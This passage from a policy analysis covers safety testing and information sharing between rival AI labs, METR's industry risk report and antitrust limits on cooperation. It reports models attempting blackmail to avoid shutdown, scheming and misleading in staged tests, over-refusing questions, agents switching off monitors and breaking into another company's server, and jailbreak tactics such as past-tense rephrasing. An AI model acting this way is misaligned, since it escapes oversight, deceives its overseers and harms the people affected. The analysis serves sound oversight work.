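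Claude did less well against jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, for instance by translating it. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 described effective tactics for promoting racism when OpenAI put the question in the past tense, while o3 and o4-mini did not. In another test, the models had to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer. In the hardest prompt, which fooled all but one of them, the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the lesson.

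OpenAI also asked factual questions with web browsing switched off, and the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but made up more facts.

Apollo Research helped design the scheming tests, which ran each model through 13 staged situations 100 times each. In one, a model could get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and would do much better at its task by breaking the promise. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed most. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost the same. OpenAI found Opus 4 harder to monitor than o3 because its written reasoning often avoided the language of lying even when the model went on to mislead.

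Anthropic focused on long conversations and unusual situations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an online summary of Anthropic's report, agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated interactions with the models. An investigator agent also ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns apiece. Researchers added fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a person medical care.

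GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users do harm. They gave detailed help with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong motive. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up agreeing with users who seemed delusional. The most cautious model was o3, which refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most respects.

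The same summary lists several weaknesses in Anthropic's method. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, and most of its test software didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. Some tests also involved writing the start of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's interface doesn't let outsiders do.

### What the labs learned

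OpenAI concluded that reasoning models did best overall, which matched its own earlier results. It valued Anthropic's less conventional tests, such as those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and thought standard tools would make the next exercise easier. Anthropic welcomed the precedent, but its team expected such coordinated work to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025).

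The results were already going out of date when the companies published them, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month. Both companies have since replaced their models several times. The exercise is now useful mainly as evidence of how rivals behave when testing each other.

### How far to trust a rival's verdict

A competitor has the skill and motive to find faults in a rival's models, but also a reason to exaggerate them. When OpenAI tested Claude, an automatic grader scored it slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the disguised questions. OpenAI could have published the raw scores without comment. Instead, its staff read a large selection of the errors and decided that most of the gap came from the grader, which often marked a polite redirection as a failure.

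The opposite danger is that a lab goes easy on a rival that is testing the lab's models at the same time, or will do so next year. Each company praised some of the other's models and criticised some of its own. Outsiders can't tell whether this reflects fairness or politeness, because each company chose its own tests and decided how to describe the results.

Tests that a lab has built around its own models also distort comparisons. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, independently of each other. If the tester keeps only the prompts that made its own model fail and tries them on both, its own model fails every time and the rival's fails 5% of the time. The rival's model looks far safer, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI similarly tested whether users could push a model into breaking a rule by replaying prompts on Claude that human testers had found to work on particular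 OpenAI models, so Claude's narrow lead means little. Such a test can instead favor the tester's own model if the lab has since trained it to resist those prompts.

The exercise was more fundamentally limited as oversight because neither company examined an unreleased model, so neither could have stopped a dangerous release. They also didn't look at how the other monitored its agents or protected its model weights. Lawfare suggests that the labs may have tested only public models because they feared attracting regulators' attention.

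### The access dispute and the abandoned repeat

News broke in August 2025, before the results of the joint tests came out, that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI's staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of use. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

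Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, interviewed Wojciech Zaremba about the exercise. Zaremba said that joint testing matters more now that AI has reached a "consequential" stage, and that he expected competition to stay fierce even as safety teams work together. The dispute supports his prediction about competition. It also shows why rival labs need a separate contract for testing, since a lab can close an ordinary customer account over an unrelated quarrel.

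No lab appears to have completed a second exercise of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic came close in 2026, as The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. They and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement. Under the terms reported in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to the models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed for unknown reasons.

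Ehsan, who writes for investors, offers two possible explanations. The tested lab would have its rival's warnings in writing, a legal risk that labs outside the deal avoid. The tester could also use the model's answers for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one.

In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed going further than the abandoned deal by letting competitors run their own tests on each lab's new models before release. 李 reports in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* that Musk would check the logs for signs of distillation and would like labs to publish their testing software. Musk's lab and its rivals would all get an early look at each other's models.

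Checking the logs could work, because safety tests can be fairly small. OpenAI's disguised questions used about 1,200 prompts per model, and its scheming tests took 1,300 runs. A limit on requests could allow tests like these and make large-scale copying difficult. But the logs would also show the tested lab exactly what its rival looks for, and the lab could train its next model to pass. It would be safer for an outsider to keep the logs.

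Labs can still test competitors' public models without a two-way deal. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did so for an Anthropic research programme, and in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* they describe models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. They warn that they tailored their scenarios to the models used in development, so the problem with comparisons remains.

### Opening internal models to rivals

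Neither the 2025 exercise nor the abandoned deal covered models that a lab uses only internally, such as the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Under a proposal called internal model transparency, once a lab started using a model internally, it would have to give researchers at other labs access to the same model. They would use it through an interface, and the lab that built it would keep the weights.

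Rival safety teams could then look for faults that the lab had missed. But the proposal's main purpose is to make it less profitable to race to automate AI research. Suppose there are five equal labs, and one builds an internal model that makes research 50% faster. At present only that lab speeds up, but under the rule all five would, so the lab would have paid for the model without gaining a lead. Each lab would have a reason to let the others build such models and to spend its own money elsewhere. If they all did this, progress would slow without a regulator having to limit its pace or judge whether any model is safe. It would also be harder for one company to become the only one with the most powerful AI.

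The same example shows how the rule could speed up research instead of slowing it. If each lab normally does one unit of research a year, the five together do 5.5 units when only one has the new model and 7.5 when all of them do. The rule slows progress only if labs respond by building such models later or not at all. They may not, because models that program well also earn a lot from customers. Even the proposal's author expects the rule to speed up the field at first by bringing lagging labs back into the race. The rule would also show each lab how strong its rivals' internal models are, which can make a close race more dangerous.

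Theft is harder to prevent here than in a safety test. Researchers who use a rival's model for their daily work need to send it far more requests than a tester does, so a strict limit would defeat the purpose. Without one, they could collect plenty of outputs for distillation. Hackers would also have more accounts to steal, and a model that tends to attack other systems would be running in five companies instead of one.

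Enforcement would be difficult as well. A lab could give rivals a weakened copy, charge an absurd price or argue that a model its staff use every day is still being tested. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare the model rivals get with the one the staff use, and the American government has too few technical experts for that. Someone would also have to decide which labs the rule covers. A rule for American labs alone would leave Chinese labs free to automate their research, while a wider one would give Chinese researchers access to America's strongest internal models.

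A narrower rule would probably be better for safety purposes. A lab could give only its rivals' safety teams access to its internal models, with only enough requests to run their tests.

### When a rival's test counts as evidence

A competitor's findings are more believable if it had little chance to skew them. Before either lab gets access, each should give a neutral party its tests, the number of times it will run them and its scoring method. Otherwise a lab could run twenty tests and publish only the three that make its rival look worst. The tested lab shouldn't see the tests beforehand, because it could train its model to pass them. Testers should be free to follow up surprises, as long as they say which findings came from unplanned tests. People who don't know which company's model wrote an answer should recheck a sample of the automatic scores.

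Both labs also need access to models at the same stage of development, with the same safeguards switched off. Differences between the products make this harder. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of developer instructions that the Claude models lacked, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison in 2025. With that layer, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 on the maths tutor test. Leaving it out made the comparison fairer but less informative about the product that customers used. Testers could publish results with and without the layer.

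The labs should agree in advance on a publication date and on what they may redact. They should submit their reports before seeing each other's, as isolated parallel teams do. This also prevents them from trading favours or taking revenge. The testers should stay off model development for a while, like members of a clean team.

The neutral party would also settle disputes by rerunning the tests behind a contested finding. A government institute could do this, and OpenAI has suggested that the American and British institutes are well placed to help standardise tests. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw. A rival reports 16 of these flaws but also wrongly reports a flaw in 24 of the 80 sound models, so only 40% of its reports are right. If reruns confirm all 16 real flaws and eliminate 20 of the 24 false alarms, 80% of the remaining reports are right.

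## Passing warnings through an intermediary

Labs can learn about each other's problems without giving rivals access to their models. They can send warnings to an intermediary that receives information from several competitors and passes on only what they have agreed to share. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, runs the main arrangement of this kind. METR has tried a different design, in which one evaluator sees confidential information from several labs and publishes what it can say about all of them.

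### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all six signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with their lawyers on its scope. They were still the only members in June 2026, as the Forum's director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). xAI and the Chinese labs are not members.

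The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who is behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

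A model that switches off its own monitor doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. A lab could treat it as a vulnerability or as evidence of autonomy, but all the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities involve somebody attacking the model. A lab that didn't want to report the incident could plausibly decide that the agreement doesn't cover it, and because sharing is voluntary, it could also withhold the information without giving a reason.

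Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. For example, a lab that receives a set of jailbreaks may generate training data from them to teach its own model to resist them. Outsiders can't check whether members respect these limits.

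In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. A lab loses little by sharing most of this information. The Forum gives no example of a member telling the others what an unreleased model could do, although the third category allows it.

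The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its public page on the scheme, lists three updates. None gives the number of warnings or describes a case in which a warning led to a fix. The only senders named are Anthropic and OpenAI, for early briefings on their published research into jailbreaks (Anthropic) and threats (OpenAI). Outsiders can confirm that the agreement exists, who signed it and roughly what it covers, but not whether all six members contribute or whether any has ever sent a warning that embarrassed it. The Forum calls the first year's results promising, but it depends on the industry for support. Each year it could publish the number of warnings in each category, how long they took to arrive and how many recipients changed something, without revealing what the warnings said.

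### Why six labs may share more readily than two

In the earlier game of warnings, the sender lost 4 and the receiver gained 10. Suppose six labs each send one warning per round through an intermediary, which expels any lab that withholds one. A lab that shares loses 4 and receives five warnings worth 50, for a gain of 46 in every round. A lab that withholds gains 50 once and nothing afterwards. If *w* is again the weight a lab puts on the next round, sharing pays if

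46/(1 − *w*) ≥ 50, which means *w* ≥ 0.08.

With only two labs, the threshold was 0.4. A group can therefore keep sharing even when its members care much less about the future.

This assumes that telling five competitors hurts the sender no more than telling one, which is plausible for a list of hackers' addresses. If the sender loses 4 for every competitor that hears the warning, it loses 20 per round and the threshold is 0.4 again. The intermediary must also be able to tell when a member is withholding something, and the Forum has not described how it would check.

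### Sharing, reporting and responding

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum argued that people confuse three activities that need different rules. In the last row's example, an agent switches off its monitor and breaks into another company's server.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
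| Who takes part | Labs, researchers and governments tell each other | A lab tells an authority, usually because the law requires it | The lab's own staff, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent | To let the authority oversee the industry | To contain the damage and repair it |
| Example | The lab tells competitors how the agent got round the monitor | The lab notifies the regulator of the break-in | Staff stop the agent and help the victim secure its server |

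The Forum's main concern is that a lab will share less with its competitors if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. It would leave near misses and minor incidents to voluntary sharing, partly because too many trivial reports could make the serious ones harder to spot. It also warns against deadlines that force a lab to explain an incident before anyone has found the cause.

These are reasonable points, but they suit the Forum's members, because they leave many uncomfortable cases to the labs' own discretion. Even a serious incident can fall below the legal threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to Californian officials, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules don't require an independent investigation.

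A legislator could address the Forum's concern without leaving such cases to the labs by basing the duty to report on what happened, whether or not the lab had told its competitors. A lab would then gain nothing by withholding information from them.

### Distillation and the motive to share

The clearest known use of the Forum's channel is to counter model copying. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, meaning distillation that breaches the model owner's terms of service. Bloomberg Law relied on unnamed sources and didn't report that the other three members took part.

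The labs have a clear reason to cooperate on this. Suppose Anthropic blocks a group of accounts that are collecting Claude's answers. The people behind them can move on to ChatGPT or Gemini, and the cheap model they build will still compete with Claude. Anthropic therefore benefits when OpenAI and Google block them too, even if neither ever sends a warning back. In the game of warnings, if the sender loses 4 by sending a warning but gains 5 when the receiver acts on it, the sender still comes out ahead in a single round, so sharing depends little on patience or trust.

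Meserole argues for stopping this kind of copying on safety grounds. Distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards, so a hostile state could use the copy for cyberattacks. If the copier releases it openly, criminals can use it too. This is a serious argument, but the labs would have wanted to protect their revenue anyway, so we can't tell from this example how much safety alone would motivate them.

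A better test would be a warning that makes other labs safer but does nothing for the sender's sales, such as an admission that the sender's own agents had evaded their monitor. No lab has publicly said that it sent such a warning through the Forum. The distillation case is good evidence that the channel works when labs want to use it, but weak evidence that they would use it to admit their own failures. Labs want legal protection even when they share information about distillation. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets competitors share, especially on that subject.

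### The cryptography statement and the Paris Call

Labs can also send a warning to a government, which then helps decide who else to tell. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses.

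The companies have not said what they told each other, or whether they warned other labs before the announcement. The statement is a good example of two competitors coordinating a disclosure, but this would be harder after an embarrassing failure inside one lab. Here neither company had to admit a fault of its own, since the weaknesses lie in mathematics that everyone uses, and the announcement also publicized what their unreleased models can do. Secrecy would not have helped them for long, because if two labs found such weaknesses separately, a third could probably do so too.

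The Paris Call of November 2026 comes closer to covering that kind of failure. Its text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to information sharing and early warning in general. They also "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber and "AI control incidents", including between AI companies. An agent that switches off its monitor would fit that description much better than the Forum's categories. The text also mentions early signs of serious harm, which could include near misses.

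But the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They named nobody to receive the alerts and set no deadline for sending them. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. By either count, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are the only Forum members that signed. Google shares information through the Forum but did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.

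### One evaluator with access to four labs

The Forum passes on warnings but doesn't judge the companies that send them. METR tried to judge them in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, to find out whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out the plan to assess each company as a whole and then combine the results.

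Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They also told METR about some incidents privately. METR used these, along with public reports and its own tests, to compare how far agents had overstepped their instructions or hidden what they did. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report on the industry, which runs to more than 300 pages.

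METR's main conclusion was that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running through a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

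The joint report allows METR to describe a weakness without telling customers which lab has it. For instance, METR's summary reports that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, but doesn't name the weaker ones. A lab has less to fear from such a report, so it may show the evaluator more. However, the reader can't tell whether the whole industry is weak or only one company. If three labs' monitors each caught 95% of harmful actions and the fourth caught 55%, the average would be 85%, the same as if all four had caught 85%. An evaluator could solve this by also publishing the range without names.

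Averages can also reveal confidential results when there are few participants. A lab that knows its own monitor caught 95% could work out that the other three averaged about 82%. With only two participants, it could calculate its competitor's exact figure.

METR named Anthropic when it described how its researcher attacked the company's monitoring system from inside. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. If an evaluator names only the labs that give it the deepest access, it may make openness look like a mistake. It would be fairer to state which labs refused the same test.

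METR also has to protect the four companies' secrets from each other. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff may not comment on a lab based on non-public information. These rules work well for separate evaluations, but whoever writes a joint report has to read confidential information from all the companies, which makes that person an attractive recruit for any of them.

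A joint report also takes time. METR's report covered February and March and came out in May, but a lab whose model is vulnerable to a new jailbreak needs to know the same day. The labs therefore need a fast channel for warnings as well as an evaluator who can judge them.

### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

The American nuclear industry combined auditing with information sharing between competitors in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it founded within a year of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months before the accident, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the signs but noticed their mistake in time. No clear warning reached Three Mile Island, where the same type of valve stuck open and the operators also misread the signs.

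INPO collects reports of such events, picks out those that matter to other plants and tells its members what to change. About every two years, it also sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other companies. The team watches people work and checks whether the plant has made the changes. The Forum has not described any such check on what its members do with a warning.

INPO rates every plant on a scale from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant rated poorly has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could shut down their own plants. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

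AI labs have no equivalent of these ratings. METR's private reports come closest, but METR hasn't announced a common scale or a meeting at which the labs' chief executives see each other's results. Those executives would also find such a meeting harder to accept than nuclear executives did, because an AI lab could use a competitor's bad rating to win a contract. In 1979 most nuclear companies were local monopolies that couldn't take each other's customers.

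Nuclear companies also face financial pressure, because the industry's mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. No insurer has announced a similar arrangement for frontier labs, so a lab that leaves the Forum or refuses METR doesn't lose its insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine a company or close its plant, backs up INPO's peer pressure. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner did not solve the problems. In 1987 the commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put strong pressure on the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

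Even together, INPO and the commission can miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the top of the reactor vessel, which neither had noticed in their inspections. American plants have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than in 1979, but not all of the improvement is due to INPO, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident.

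Frontier labs in the United States don't need an operating licence that a regulator could suspend. The Information reports that the standards body Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would work without government oversight. If a lab ignored that body the way Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO, the other labs could complain, but no regulator could shut the lab down.

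## Keeping exchanges between rivals lawful

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so competition (antitrust) law limits what they may agree on or tell each other. It applies whether they talk at a standards body, through the Frontier Model Forum or informally. It allows most warnings about attacks and failures, but discussing what they will release and when carries much greater legal risk.

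### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main American law against cartels. Its first section prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints, and that they use two standards. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

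Either way, a violation requires an agreement. A lab that postpones a model on its own breaks no antitrust law, even if a competitor then does the same. OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company can go from acting alone to making an agreement. OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and a court might then see an agreement to limit output.

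The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil antitrust cases, and the FTC can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers who win receive three times their losses. Even if federal officials promise not to act against a lab, states and customers can still sue it.

### Why exchanging information can be illegal

Companies can weaken competition without promising each other anything. Suppose two labs plan to release a model in March because each fears that the other will. If they tell each other that June is more realistic, both can delay their releases until then, and customers wait three months longer.

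The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969). Makers of cardboard boxes had asked each other what price they had last quoted to a particular customer. They hadn't agreed to charge the same price, and a company that learned a rival's price could still undercut it. The Court nevertheless found a violation, because in a market with few important sellers the exchange tended to keep prices stable.

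In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed an employee to pursue a claim that 14 oil companies had held down salaries by exchanging pay data. Under the court's analysis, an exchange is more suspect when there are few competitors with similar products, and when the information is recent, private and specific to each company. There are few frontier labs and their products are similar, so their best protection is to exchange information that has little to do with how they compete.

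### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A single meeting can be enough, because European courts presume that a company that learns a rival's plans and stays in the market will take them into account. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. The case concerned technology rather than prices, so labs could face a similar risk if they turn a shared minimum safety standard into a maximum. An agreement can escape the ban if it benefits customers, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place, but companies have had to judge this for themselves since 2004. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call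 to slow down*, writes that Europe has nobody to ask for the kind of waiver Amodei wants in the United States. This is nearly right, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. A lab that also sells in Europe would still be subject to Article 101 even if it had an American waiver.

### Sorting exchanges by legal risk

No court has ruled on a safety exchange between AI labs, so the ratings below only apply the general principles.

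| Exchange | Legal risk | Reason | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack indicators | Very low | Hackers' addresses reveal nothing about prices or plans | Each lab decides for itself which accounts to block |
| Test results | Low for models on sale, moderate for unreleased ones | Results for an unreleased model show rivals what is coming | Describe the failure and the test, but not the model's overall ability or stage of development |
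| Safety methods | Low to moderate | Joint research usually helps customers, but labs that all promise to use one method stop competing to find a better one | Leave every lab free to use something else |
| Release dates | High | Rivals can relax or hurry according to each other's plans | Announce the date to everyone, or tell only the government |
| Computing plans | High | They show how fast each lab can expand | Have an outsider combine old figures |
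| Agreement to delay a model | Very high | A court may treat it as a limit on output, illegal per se | Each lab decides alone, or a law requires the delay |

The commercial value a lab gives up by sharing information is a poor guide to the legal risk. Sharing a safety method with a rival may give away a lot but carries fairly little legal risk, while sharing a release date is much riskier, however brief the disclosure.

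Suppose a lab's agent switched off its monitor by editing a settings file, and the lab wants to warn its rivals. It could describe what happened and suggest they check whether their agents can do the same, with little legal risk. If the lab adds that it is holding back its next model until spring, it has told its rivals about its future plans. If it offers to wait as long as they do, it is proposing an agreement to limit output. A lawyer could delete the last two points without making the warning less useful.

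Sharing attack indicators can also create legal risk if labs agree on how to respond to them. When one lab reports a suspicious account, each of the others can decide for itself whether to block it. But if they all promise to refuse service to the same customer, a court may treat this as a boycott.

### Agreeing to delay a model

Labs may sometimes have good reasons to delay releases together. President Trump's order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before a release. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a hypothetical case in which several companies want to give the government longer but fear losing ground if they do so alone. Agreeing to wait would solve this problem but could be illegal.

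In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies antitrust law to Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pausing, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a safety test and other labs stop work on similar models. Labs face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to stop. A formal agreement among them to stop could be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the labs, but one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work.

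A pause is hard to sustain without clear commitments, notices to the other labs, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead observes that these same features would prove to a court that an agreement existed.

The labs couldn't count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers couldn't ask a court to decide otherwise for their industry.

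There is some room to argue that an agreed AI pause would be lawful. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where the Supreme Court wrote that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. The Court applied the rule of reason anyway, because college teams need some common rules to have a sport at all, but it still struck down the restriction. Felstead thinks a court might look more kindly on an AI pause triggered by independent tests, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the labs. But a lab's lawyers also have to consider that it might take years of lawsuits to find out.

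### What lowers the risk

The Justice Department and the FTC set out the usual precautions in their collaboration guidelines of 2000. The agencies were less concerned when competitors shared old data rather than current figures or future plans, combined figures rather than a single company's, or technical information rather than prices, output, costs or strategy.

In 1996 the same agencies set numerical limits for surveys of prices and wages among hospitals and doctors. They would normally not challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and none accounted for more than 25% of it. The results also could not let readers work out any one provider's data. The agencies withdrew these rules in 2023, but they still show what enforcers once considered harmless.

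AI labs could apply such rules to figures on computing or safety spending, but not to urgent warnings, which have to be current and specific. A three-month delay probably makes a price harmless to share, but it may make a jailbreak warning useless. A lab also can't learn from a combined figure which setting its agent might edit. The sender should instead make an urgent warning safe by leaving out all strategic information.

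A neutral intermediary can remove strategic information from a warning before passing it on. But companies can also exchange information illegally through an intermediary, as the oil companies in *Todd v. Exxon* allegedly did through an outside consultant. Lawyers can approve a written agenda and stop a conversation that drifts towards release dates. If reviewers must see a rival's secrets, the labs can use clean teams. None of these safeguards would make an agreement to delay a model legally safe, because the legal risk comes from the agreement itself.

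### The guidelines and their withdrawal

The 2000 guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse collaboration between competitors in any industry. They included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally not challenge, unless the agreement was illegal per se. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, a share the leading AI labs together would almost certainly have exceeded. Another covered joint research when there were at least three other comparable research efforts, and a small group of labs might have qualified for it.

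The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect later developments in the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. He now chairs the FTC, which led Felstead to suggest in March 2026 that the commission might be willing to write new guidelines.

The two agencies opened a joint public inquiry in 2026 into what should replace the guidelines. Just Security lists several groups that asked for the replacement to cover AI safety or security, including RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still under way, and the agencies had issued nothing on AI security by early August. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American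 official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November, and there is no sign that the agencies had published any by early December.

### Four proposed remedies

| Remedy | What it could cover | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
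| Safe harbour in new agency guidelines | Warnings, shared tests, joint research | Federal agencies promise not to object | States and customers can still sue |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Excludes agreements to limit output |
| Exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law | Warnings and technical help; in the current bill, agreed delays too | A complete defence, if the labs can prove their purpose | Needs an act of Congress and could shelter collusion |
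| Business review letter | One plan that the labs describe in advance | The Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge the plan | Often takes months, and customers can still sue |

The two agencies could issue new guidelines without Congress and amend them as the technology changed. A good precedent is their April 2014 announcement that antitrust shouldn't be a roadblock to "legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They issued it after finding that lawyers' warnings had made some companies hesitant to share. Doubts remained, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later.

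Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit what they would have to pay if they lose a lawsuit. If a court found that a venture had harmed customers by $200 million, the labs would owe $600 million without the notification and $200 million with it. Just Security objects that the procedure suits formal ventures, while researchers often need to talk before anyone has drafted a contract. The objection is fair for a sudden warning, but less so for a lasting arrangement such as the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, which took about a year to negotiate. Felstead would amend the law to allow limits on output for narrow safety reasons, with a time limit and outside review.

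A business review letter is the most cautious option. In 2000 the Justice Department used one to tell the Electric Power Research Institute that it didn't intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share information about cyberattacks. The agencies can answer more quickly when they choose to, though the usual complaint is that letters take too long. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

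### The bill before Congress

The most developed exemption is the bipartisan Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both chambers introduced on 23 July 2026. It borrows its approach from the 2015 law. The bill's six categories of risk include the theft or distillation of models by hostile states, help with weapons, and AI that reduces people's ability to monitor it or shut it down. An agent that switches off its monitor would fit this last category better than any category in the Forum's agreement.

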